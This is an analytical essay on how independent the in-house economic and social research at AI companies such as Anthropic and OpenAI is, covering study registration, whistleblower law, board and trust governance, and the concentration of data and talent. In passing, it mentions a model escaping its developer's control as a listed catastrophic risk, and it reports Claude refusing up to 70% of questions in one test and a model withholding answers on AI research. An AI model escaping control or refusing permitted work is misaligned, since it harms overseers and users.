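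Registration would be harder to enforce for research at an AI company than for drug trials. A trial has to recruit patients, which takes months and leaves traces, whereas an economist with access to usage data can try an analysis in an afternoon and register it only if the result looks good. An outside body could keep the register and occasionally compare it with the company's logs of who queried the data and when. The company would also have to decide what counts as a study, because the same teams do product research that nobody expects them to publish. Some studies of weapons or computer security might need vague titles in the register.

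An in-house institute could publish a dated list of its projects every three months, which would be simpler than full registration. The list would include each project's research question, its start date and whether it is continuing, published or closed. It could also give the reason for closing a project, such as poor data, a security risk or a management decision. Researchers would not have to commit to a method in advance, so a list would suit exploratory work better than full registration. It would have given readers some information in the OpenAI dispute, where neither side has said which studies were in question. Neither a register nor a list would include projects that managers turned down at the start, although an institute could list rejected proposals too.

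### Protection for staff who speak out

Employees know about withheld studies even without a register, but they may face serious consequences for mentioning them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned when he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because these cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not illegal. Withholding an unflattering study is usually legal too, so those laws may not protect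 an employee who reports it.

California has gone further than most states. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects employees who report an AI developer's violations of the act to the authorities. The act forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this lets employees correct their company's statements about its safety, though only to the government. If a company made a risk report seriously misleading by leaving out a finding, an employee who told the state's Attorney General would probably be protected.

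Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents can also report a danger when nobody has broken a law, but only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. LawAI contrasts this with New York law, which covers significant harm to even one person. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although companies often use them to test models.

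SB 53 would not have covered Cunningham's complaint, because job losses aren't among the harms it lists. According to the text at FindLaw, the law protects safety researchers only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, which excludes journalists and outside researchers. Within these limits the protection is fairly strong. An employee who sues must show that reporting the danger contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 for each violation, so a lawsuit is a bigger threat to a company than the fine.

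There is still no federal law written for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The proposal covers people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, a much lower threshold than 50 deaths. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far but want Congress to close three gaps. Even this wording would be a poor fit for research on wages or employment, which has little to do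 with safety in the usual sense.

The Information reported that OpenAI had updated its rules for handling whistleblowers' complaints, after similar steps by Anthropic, and no longer made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their shares. It also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group, asked AI companies to publish their policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A company's policy can help an employee who reports wrongdoing internally, but the company can rewrite it, and a policy on wrongdoing doesn't obviously cover an economist whose paper has waited a year for approval.

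OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni and Korbak had used disappearing messages to talk to him. All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. The three researchers had argued inside the company against designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI said publicly that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described, and that it does not fire people for raising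 concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. SB 53 might protect part of what they did. Balesni says he took his concerns to a senior executive and a board member, who may count as people with authority over him, but the law doesn't protect messages to Greenblatt. The dismissals seem to have affected others. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns, so they may also be slower to tell anyone about a study that was never published.

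A narrower right would carry less risk for companies. An employment contract could let researchers say publicly that they had finished a study on a given subject and that the company had decided not to release it, without describing the methods or results. Trade secrets would stay private in most cases, since a subject such as "the effect of AI agents on hiring by our business customers" reveals little to a competitor. Legislators and journalists would at least know which studies to ask for.

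## What independence consists of

A contract that let researchers reveal the existence of an unpublished study would give them one small power and leave the others with the company. Independence is the freedom to choose questions, reach conclusions and publish them without the consent of a party that has a stake in the result. In practice it depends on who holds six powers:

1. hiring and dismissing the head and the researchers
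2. setting the budget, which at an AI company includes computing power
3. choosing the research questions
4. granting access to data
5. deciding what to publish, in what form and when
6. ending the arrangement, by closing the body or merging it into another department

Most research bodies hold some of the six powers but not all, because the powers come from different sources. An employment contract or a civil service law governs dismissal, a yearly spending decision governs the budget, and a privacy policy or data agreement governs access to data. A tenured economist at a university can choose her questions, publish what she likes and keep her job, but she can't see a chatbot's usage data. An economist at the company that runs the chatbot can see that data but may have none of the university economist's freedoms.

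The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official jobs figures, has strong control of publication. It announces release dates long in advance, and although the president's economic advisers see the main figures shortly beforehand, they can't change them. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau reported weak hiring in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. The Bureau published its next report on the planned date, and it showed even weaker hiring. Congress has no say over the figures but controls the budget, and in October a dispute there over spending shut down much of the government and delayed the September jobs report from 3 October to 20 November.

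A company can likewise use a power it has kept to get round one it has given away. If it promised never to block a paper, it could still withdraw the author's access to data, cut the team's computing power or decline to replace people who leave. Outsiders would struggle to tell that any of these decisions was a response to the paper. Anthropic has accepted that the source of funding matters even for an outside firm. It will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

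### Independence, accuracy and accountability

People who call for an independent institute often want accurate findings or someone to answer for mistakes. A research body is accurate if its findings are true, and accountable if it must explain itself to someone who can impose consequences. It can be independent, accurate or accountable without being either of the other two.

In a 2023 paper in Science, Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found that 63% to 83% of the global warming projections Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. But Exxon employed the scientists and could cut back their work, as it did in the 1980s. No outside body could make the company explain why its public statements cast doubt on their findings.

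Independence is separate from accuracy and accountability. A retired fund manager who lives on his savings and predicts a crash in his newsletter every year is completely independent, because nobody can dismiss him or stop him from publishing. But he is usually wrong and faces no consequences when he is. Enron's accounts in the late 1990s were neither independent nor accurate, since the company's own executives prepared them and hid its debts. The executives were still legally accountable for the accounts, and several went to prison after the company collapsed.

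An independent institute could publish bad economics, but its mistakes would be less likely to favour the company, which is the reason for wanting independence. It would still need some accountability, because researchers whom nobody can overrule might publish careless work or customers' secrets.

### Four research bodies compared

The closest precedent for an institute inside an AI company is probably the JPMorganChase Institute, which the bank founded in 2015. The bank employs the researchers, who study its customers' account records after it has removed names and other identifying details. The Institute's first report used these records to show how much Americans' incomes vary from month to month, which surveys capture poorly.

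The table compares it with the Anthropic Institute, OpenAI's Economic Research team and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. "Unknown" means the public documents do not settle the point.

| Power | Anthropic Institute | OpenAI's Economic Research team | JPMorganChase Institute | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and dismissal | Anthropic; a co-founder is the head | OpenAI; in late 2025 the chief economist reported to the chief global affairs officer | The bank | The president appoints and can dismiss the commissioner; most staff are civil servants |
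| Budget | Anthropic; amount unknown | OpenAI; amount unknown | The bank; amount unknown | Congress, normally every year |
| Questions | The Institute, with the Trust and other staff; final say unknown | Final say unknown | Final say unknown | Mostly set by law and long-running surveys |
| Data | Anthropic's records; right to see them unknown | OpenAI's records; right to see them unknown | The bank's records; right to see them unknown | Its own surveys and state records |
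| Publication | No rule announced | Unknown | Unknown | The Bureau, on dates announced in advance |
| Ending it | Anthropic | OpenAI | The bank | Congress |

The three company columns are nearly identical. In each, the company can dismiss the staff, cut the budget and close the body. Neither Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of the Institute nor its May agenda includes a charter, a budget or a rule on publication. Anthropic has not made public any rule that lets the Institute publish over management's objection.

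If the chief executive wanted to stop a paper, the researchers would have to rely on Jack Clark. He is hard to push aside because the seven co-founders each have one vote on how to use their joint majority, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But a successor hired from outside would not have this protection, because it belongs to Clark and not to the Institute.

The JPMorganChase Institute has lasted more than a decade, which suggests that a company can keep publishing research from its private records without doing itself much harm. It is weak evidence of what a company does when the results are unwelcome, however, because its reports are mostly about customers' finances, and a finding that incomes are unstable doesn't embarrass a bank. Anthropic has assigned its Institute to study the effects of Anthropic's own product.

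Central banks are a better test, because their economists study the effects of the bank's own policies. The US Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, without annual funding from Congress, and its staff papers carry a notice that the views are the authors' own. In a 2021 paper, Brian Fabo, Martina Jančoková, Elisabeth Kempf and Ľuboš Pástor compared 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. Central bank economists' studies found larger effects on output and inflation than academics' studies did. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output had better careers afterwards. A survey of central banks also found that managers were heavily involved in research.

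Central bank economists may simply understand the policy better, although that doesn't easily explain the pattern in careers. The study suggests that it matters whom a body is independent from. Laws that protect a central bank from the government don't protect its economists from their managers. Similarly, an AI company could be free of pressure from investors while its researchers had no protection from the company.

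### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic's governance most able to give the Institute some protection from management. It has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, reports that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. Anthropic says that trustees own no shares in the company, receive none of its profits and are paid only for their time.

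The trustees are better protected than the Institute's staff. But their one-year terms are short compared with the 14-year terms of Federal Reserve governors, and the membership has changed almost completely. Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty.

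The Trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to appoint directors willing to do so. The Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. But Morley and colleagues mention only notice, and according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the Trust's special share has no vote on general shareholder matters.

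The Trust's control of Anthropic's board is less secure than it looks. According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board. By early October, one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three Trust appointees and three other directors, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous loops.

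Anthropic then changed the structure for the share sale. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors outright and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must agree to that director's appointment or removal. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an exemption in stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee. If these accounts are right, the trustees can't change a majority of the board without the agreement of a committee that includes a founder.

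Stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, with a large enough majority. Anthropic calls this a failsafe for an experimental structure, and the required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The trust agreement was not public when loops wrote, shortly before the filing.

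The trustees helped draw up the Institute's agenda, so people with no shares in Anthropic had a say in which questions it studies. One question is how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior work through which they now learn a profession. Anthropic hasn't disclosed what the trustees suggested, or whether they could have insisted on a question that managers disliked.

Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to become "important inputs" for the trustees, which could help them more than it helps the Institute. The trustees would get analysis from people who can see the company's data, and Bernanke is well qualified to judge the economics. But the researchers would still work for Anthropic, under one of its founders. If somebody softened a paper before it reached the trustees, they would read the softened version. They would also read it in private, so a company under pressure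 could send a finding to the Trust instead of publishing it.

The trustees' agreement with Anthropic lets them ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. A finished paper costs almost nothing to send, and one that contains only grouped totals should not reveal customers' confidential information, so the trustees could probably obtain such a paper if they knew it existed.

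### A paper in the week before a share sale

Suppose that on 11 November 2026, a week before Anthropic (2026) set the price for its share sale, the Institute had finished a paper on whether Claude reduces entry-level hiring. The researchers found that firms that had bought Claude cut entry-level hiring by 10% and raised their hiring of experienced staff by 2%, relative to similar firms that hadn't. Entry-level workers normally make up a fifth of these firms' hires.

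The easiest way to soften the paper is to replace its headline figure, a 10% fall in hiring, with the change in total hiring, which is 0.2 × (−10%) + 0.8 × 2%, or −0.4%. A summary could then truthfully say that firms using Claude hire almost as many people as before, and put the 10% fall in an appendix. An editor who didn't know about the share sale might suggest the same change, because the total covers more workers.

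The company could easily justify a delay, too. US law restricts a company's publicity while it is registering shares for sale, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* notes. A lawyer could honestly worry that a paper on what Claude does for business customers would look like an advertisement to investors. The rules make an exception for factual business information that a company regularly publishes for its customers, so a scheduled edition of the Economic Index would be easier to defend than a new kind of study. A prospectus must not leave out facts that matter to investors, so if the lawyers thought the finding might lead to new regulation, they might add a sentence to the prospectus and still hold back the paper.

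At the Anthropic Institute, Clark and the chief executive could each delay the paper, ask for changes or stop it. Clark held about 242 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express, worth about $20 billion at the sale price of $83. A 10% fall in the share price would have cost him $2 billion on paper, although each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, which comes to about $280 million each on average.

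Clark would have been judging the paper days before the founders sold shares. He might not have held it back, since investors might have welcomed the finding. The trustees could have asked for the paper and objected to a delay, but no public document gives them a right to publish it themselves, and removing directors over one paper would have been extreme.

If OpenAI were selling shares and its economists got the same result, the chief economist could hold back the paper. So could the executive above him, who in late 2025 was also responsible for the company's reputation. Part-time economists with university posts could resign in protest, but they couldn't take the data with them.

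JPMorganChase's managers and lawyers could presumably do the same to a paper about one of the bank's own products. They would have less of a legal excuse, because US rules give large listed companies much more freedom to communicate around a share sale. For the same reason, Anthropic's excuse should weaken as it builds a record as a listed company.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics would report a fall in entry-level hiring on the planned date, whatever Anthropic thought of it. But the Bureau would probably never have made the finding in the example, because although it can see that hiring has fallen in an industry, it doesn't know which firms bought Claude.

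Announcing a publication date would take very little effort and would make interference at the Institute easier to see. If Anthropic had stated in September that a study of entry-level hiring would appear on 12 November, whatever it found, a delay would have needed a public explanation. The date would not prevent the findings from being softened. To prevent that, the researchers would also have to say in advance which figure would be the main result, as researchers do in drug trials.

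### The case against full separation

An institute could be moved out of the company and given its own board and money, but defenders of the in-house model argue that it would then lose its access to information and its influence over the company. Anthropic promises that its Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", such as what data it shares and how it releases technology. Its Societal Impacts team already uses its findings to change how Claude behaves. Employees can also raise a problem before a model goes on sale, whereas outsiders usually write about it afterwards.

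Researchers can get access to a company's internal data without joining the company. METR used such data to assess Anthropic's research, but Anthropic chose to let METR's staff in and could have ended their access at any time. An institute outside the company would need a right to the data that lasted for years and that the company couldn't cancel after a bad result.

Such a right would be easier to write for usage data than for what staff know about unreleased models and incidents. Usage data is recorded, so a contract can specify which records researchers may query and how often. Much of what staff know about models and incidents comes from meetings and conversations, which no contract can list in advance. The economists and social scientists would therefore lose less by separating than the Frontier Red Team would. Putting all three groups in one institute has made it harder for Anthropic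 to give the economists the greater independence that would suit their work.

Influence is harder to test, because outsiders can't see how often the Institute's advice changes a decision, and Anthropic chooses which examples to publicise. Outsiders may have some influence too. After METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey, the company published an index based on work records instead, although nothing shows that the criticism caused the change.

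The Health Effects Institute in Boston, founded in 1980, is a detached body that kept its influence. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have traditionally shared its costs about equally, so neither side could threaten to withdraw all the money. When industry groups disputed a Harvard study linking fine particles in the air to early deaths, the Institute arranged for other scientists to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main results, against the carmakers' interests. But researchers can study air pollution without the carmakers' secrets, while research on Claude's users depends on access to Anthropic's information.

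Managers might also stop confiding in researchers whose papers they can't block. This is the best objection to giving an institute control of publication, and it applies even if the researchers remain employees. Central banks and companies can tolerate frank internal discussion partly because staff need permission to publish it. The damage would be smaller if the right to publish covered only finished studies, not everything researchers overheard.

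Anthropic could also transfer some of the six powers and keep the others. The researchers could stay on its payroll and keep attending its meetings. The company would have 30 days to object to a finished paper, and only on grounds of privacy, security or trade secrets. Someone outside management would settle disputes. The trustees are plausible judges because they have no shares and already have a right to information, though they would need staff of their own to do it properly. Anthropic could require the Trust's consent to dismiss the Institute's head, and fix the budget for three years at a time. It could still close the Institute after an unwelcome paper, but the closure would be public.

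## The objection that companies hold a monopoly on knowledge about AI

An institute that controlled its own publications would still get its data from the company, and so would anyone who wanted to check its work. Some critics therefore object to the companies' position itself, whatever rules their institutes follow. They argue that a few developers have a knowledge monopoly, meaning that they hold important information, decide what researchers ask of it and what the public hears, and face no outside check. The objection has four premises:

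1. A few companies hold the important facts about AI's effects.
2. Those companies decide what researchers ask and which answers they release.
3. Governments and the public rely on the answers.
4. Nobody outside the companies can check them.

If all four premises were true, even an honest mistake by one company's economists could mislead legislators for years, because nobody else would be able to find it.

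### Who has made the objection

Meredith Whittaker, who left Google in 2019 after helping to organise employee protests, made an early version of this objection in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that the previous decade's advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power controlled by a few firms, rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Universities that wanted to study modern AI therefore depended on those firms, which could shape "what we do—and do not—know about AI". She compared this with the US military's influence over science during the Cold War, when dissenting researchers faced punishment.

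*Capital and CHI* (2025) extends the idea of capture to research on how people use computers, the subject of the CHI conference. The paper is mainly theoretical, so it is better at explaining how capture might work than at showing how much of it there is.

Critics in 2026 write more about people than about funding. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas describe a "Silicon Tower" in which knowledge of the newest AI is becoming concentrated. They cite OpenAI's estimate that its median researcher gets 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour, using models months ahead of those available to the public. *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, warns that economists at AI companies will probably face pressure to make AI look useful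 and safe.

Other critics suspect Anthropic of using what it knows to win political arguments, by producing the evidence for the laws it wants. Anton Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* describes three events in late 2025 that added to this suspicion. Anthropic supported SB 53. It published details of a spying campaign that had used its programming tool, Claude Code. Clark also spoke of making frontier systems more transparent and then using the findings to support further policy demands.

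### Where the facts are

Anthropic agrees that it has information that others lack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the Institute has "access to information available only to builders of frontier AI systems".

AI talent and the building of large models became concentrated in industry over about two decades. In a 2023 paper in Science, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that almost 70% of new PhDs in AI went to industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Its models in 2021 were on average 29 times as large as those from universities, a rough indication of the difference in computing power. In Stanford's AI Index, which counts notable models rather than the largest ones, industry's share was nearly 90% for 2024.

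Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago and his colleagues followed the careers of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021 by linking published papers to the Census Bureau's records of workers and employers. *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (bb.lv, 2026), a Russian version of their account, reports that 68% of these researchers worked in business by 2019, up from 48% in 2001, and that the pay gap between companies and universities grew fivefold. Researchers who moved to industry permanently published fewer papers and obtained more patents, which suggests that part of what they learned afterwards stayed with their employers.

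These figures show where the people who can study AI work, not that the companies hold all the important facts about its effects. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, told Tiku that she had to explain this to policymakers at a summit in India in February 2026. She said a worker's conversations with ChatGPT would show them only some of AI's effects, and they would learn more by watching a company redesign its workflow to do without that worker. Evidence of such changes is mostly in the records of ordinary employers, which AI companies don't control.

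AI companies hold detailed information about how people use their products, but each has this information only for its own customers. A company can therefore have a monopoly on knowledge about ChatGPT or Claude, but not about AI in general.

### Which questions get studied

Strauss and colleagues' comparison of company and university papers gives some evidence of what companies choose to study. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers classified 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability with the help of an OpenAI model, and searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with the risks of released products, such as "misinformation" and "clinician".

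About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered such subjects. The gap varies by subject, and for some subjects the companies' share is higher. The table gives the number of papers per 1,000, using counts by Strauss and colleagues, who divided the credit for joint papers between the authors' institutions.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
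| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Influence on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 4 | 4 |
| Errors, such as invented facts | 16 | 8 |

The universities wrote much more about medicine and misinformation relative to their output. The companies wrote twice as much about errors. Errors are embarrassing, but they also drive customers away, so a company has a commercial reason to study them. The two groups together wrote only 22 papers on behaviour, and none dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The universities had no product to protect, so commercial interest can't easily explain their share of this gap. They may have lacked the data, or the subject may not yet have been fashionable.

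The companies' choices have more influence on the field, however, because other researchers cite their papers more often. Company papers in the sample averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the top four universities combined.

A keyword search misses papers that use other terms. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, and their sample ends before OpenAI estimated how many users discuss suicide and before the Anthropic Institute existed. Their results are good evidence that companies neglected the risks of released products up to early 2025, but weak evidence about what has happened since.

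Economists who study AI can draw on earlier experience with technology platforms. Al Bayan's *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times column by Soumaya Keynes, mentions a study which found that European papers using platform data concentrated more on consumers than on matters such as workers' rights. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told Keynes that his team commits in advance to a scientific method, which prevents it from hiding negative results. That is a reasonable safeguard for a series like the Economic Index, because readers would notice if the company changed its method after a bad quarter, but it doesn't oblige anyone to begin a study that the company would prefer not to have.

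### Who relies on the results

Legislators use company research partly because they have little else. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who now runs an organisation on AI and workers, told Tiku that lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data on jobs. In July 2026 Google published a report on AI use that concluded AI was helping workers, not replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines.

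Official documents use company figures too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which international experts wrote for governments, puts the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. That matches the number of weekly ChatGPT users OpenAI published in September 2025. No government counts ChatGPT's users worldwide, so the experts had no official figure to use instead.

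Research from outside the companies can depend on them in less obvious ways. Chandar decided not to work at an AI company, but he used the companies' measurements in the best-known study of AI and young workers, which he wrote with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. The study uses payroll records from ADP, but it ranks occupations by exposure to AI on a scale devised by researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere, including Mishkin. It also uses the Anthropic Economic Index to separate the jobs that AI automates from those it assists.

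In *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli criticises this reliance. He objects to the mismatch between users' tasks and their jobs, and points out that Anthropic has an interest in promoting AI adoption. Researchers can test how much the mismatch matters by using another measure of exposure. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag that did so, and the study's broad conclusions held for most measures.

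Company researchers also advise officials in person. Chad Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic, joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July 2026. Anthropic said that he serves as an independent expert. Economists from OpenAI and Anthropic sat on a panel at a Stanford workshop on measuring AI's economic effects in May 2026, according to Technology Policy Institute's *BLS Data, School Phone Bans, and AI's Effects on Labor Markets* (2026). These contacts are useful because officials need to hear from people who know the data, but they become a problem when officials hear from nobody else. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School told Tiku that, according to a friend who works in Congress, lawmakers prefer experts with some connection to the industry. This account is second-hand, but if true, it would give ambitious researchers a reason to seek industry ties.

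### Who can check

Outsiders can check some of what the companies say. METR checked Anthropic's estimates of its own research speed and disagreed with some of them. Anyone with a subscription can also test a released model, and thousands of people do.

But checks that need non-public information require the company's permission, which it can refuse. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically restrict access tightly and require the company's approval for publication. They don't give a count, so it is hard to tell how common these terms are.

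Even a public model may be of limited use to researchers who study AI. According to *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* in the Hindustan Times, some researchers complained in 2026 that Anthropic had released a powerful model that would not answer questions about AI research. The company said the restrictions were necessary to prevent severe risks.

Stated more accurately, the fourth premise is that outsiders cannot check a company's private evidence without its consent. This is still a serious problem, because a company is most likely to refuse when it expects a bad result.

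### Research money and its terms

Some outsiders who might check the companies also receive money from them. In July 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to research by outside institutions on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets out the terms. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and the fund will not directly pay for anything below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and experienced non-profits can apply, but individuals can't.

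Anthropic set five priorities: AI in the workplace, help for workers changing jobs, income support, giving workers a stake in AI's gains, and public investment. Some of the possible projects could produce results unwelcome to the company. One would compare taxes on AI, including taxes on computing power and automation, and another would test whether workers do better when they help design how their employer uses AI. But much of the agenda involves testing proposals from the policy framework that Anthropic had published the month before. None of the priorities concerns whether governments should slow or restrict AI, although Anthropic says it also welcomes ambitious proposals on other subjects.

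Anthropic wants recipients who are willing to share what they learn at key milestones, because an early signal may be more useful than a late answer. The agenda gives Anthropic no power to review or block a paper, but it also doesn't guarantee that recipients may publish whatever they find, so the individual grant agreements will have to settle that. American research universities generally refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto publication, though many accept a short delay for review. Think tanks and non-profits have no such common rule, so a guarantee in the agenda itself would protect them most.

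The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million will fund research on employment and wages as well as programmes that help workers and communities adapt, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI вложит $250 млн в исследование воздействия ИИ на экономику*. Divya Siddarth, who helps to run the Foundation, said that it expects AI to have an enormous effect on the economy but has a poor idea of what that effect will be. Kommersant does not report any publication terms for the grants.

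One researcher told Keynes that grants from organisations such as OpenAI are too small to make leading academics change or withhold results. This may be true of small grants, but Anthropic has given them up for larger ones, partly because small grants were hard to manage in large numbers. At $5 million to $30 million each, $200 million pays for between 7 and 40 projects. An economist who loses a $50,000 grant can probably find the money elsewhere, whereas a research centre that employs 20 people on a $20 million grant may have to dismiss them if the sponsor doesn't renew it. The centre could publish everything it finds and still avoid proposing studies that might annoy Anthropic.

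### Careers

Jobs may influence more researchers than grants do. Tiku lists three prominent economists who joined Google or Anthropic between May and July 2026 while on leave from their universities: Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas, who went to Google from the University of Chicago. By The Economist's rough count, the big AI companies employed a few dozen economists by June, and even fairly junior ones could earn $300,000 a year or more.

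Casper thinks that the mere possibility of a job at an AI company narrows what academics study and recommend. He said that most people on his old floor at MIT had some thought of working at Anthropic in the future. He has publicly promised never to work for a big technology company, but he would accept money from AI companies through a third party because federal funding for science has become uncertain.

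A university post protects researchers on leave only if they might return to it. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there because it is hard to give up the companies' computing power, according to Zhang Yaqi's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Economists need less computing power, so they may be more willing to return. Still, Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, worries about losing professors. Two of them, Jones and Andrew Hall, are away this academic year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

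Universities share some of the blame for this shortage. Within two months of the start of the covid pandemic in 2020, nearly a third of the working papers from America's National Bureau of Economic Research were related to it. Even in 2024, the Bureau published more papers on covid than on AI. One leading academic told The Economist that he was shocked by how few of his colleagues had tried to talk to Anthropic or OpenAI. If economists neglect a subject because they think it unimportant, companies will dominate research on it even if they withhold nothing.

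### Rivals, open models and official figures

Defenders of the companies can reply that competition produces some of the missing checks, because a company has a reason to publish its rivals' faults. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models were more likely to help with misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

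This works for comparisons between products, but less well for harms that all AI products might cause, because a company that proved that chatbots make people lonely would damage its own sales along with its rivals'. Rivals also can't see each other's usage data. They do sometimes disagree about the industry, as when Amodei predicted heavy job losses and Google reported that AI was helping workers. The public therefore hears more than one interpretation, though each company still chooses which evidence to present for its own.

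Researchers have more freedom with open-weight models, which they can run without asking permission. A university can test whether such a model flatters its users, change its training and test it again. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so researchers can learn a good deal about what closed models can do by experimenting on open ones. Even Amodei, who has often warned about the risks of open-weight models, has called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

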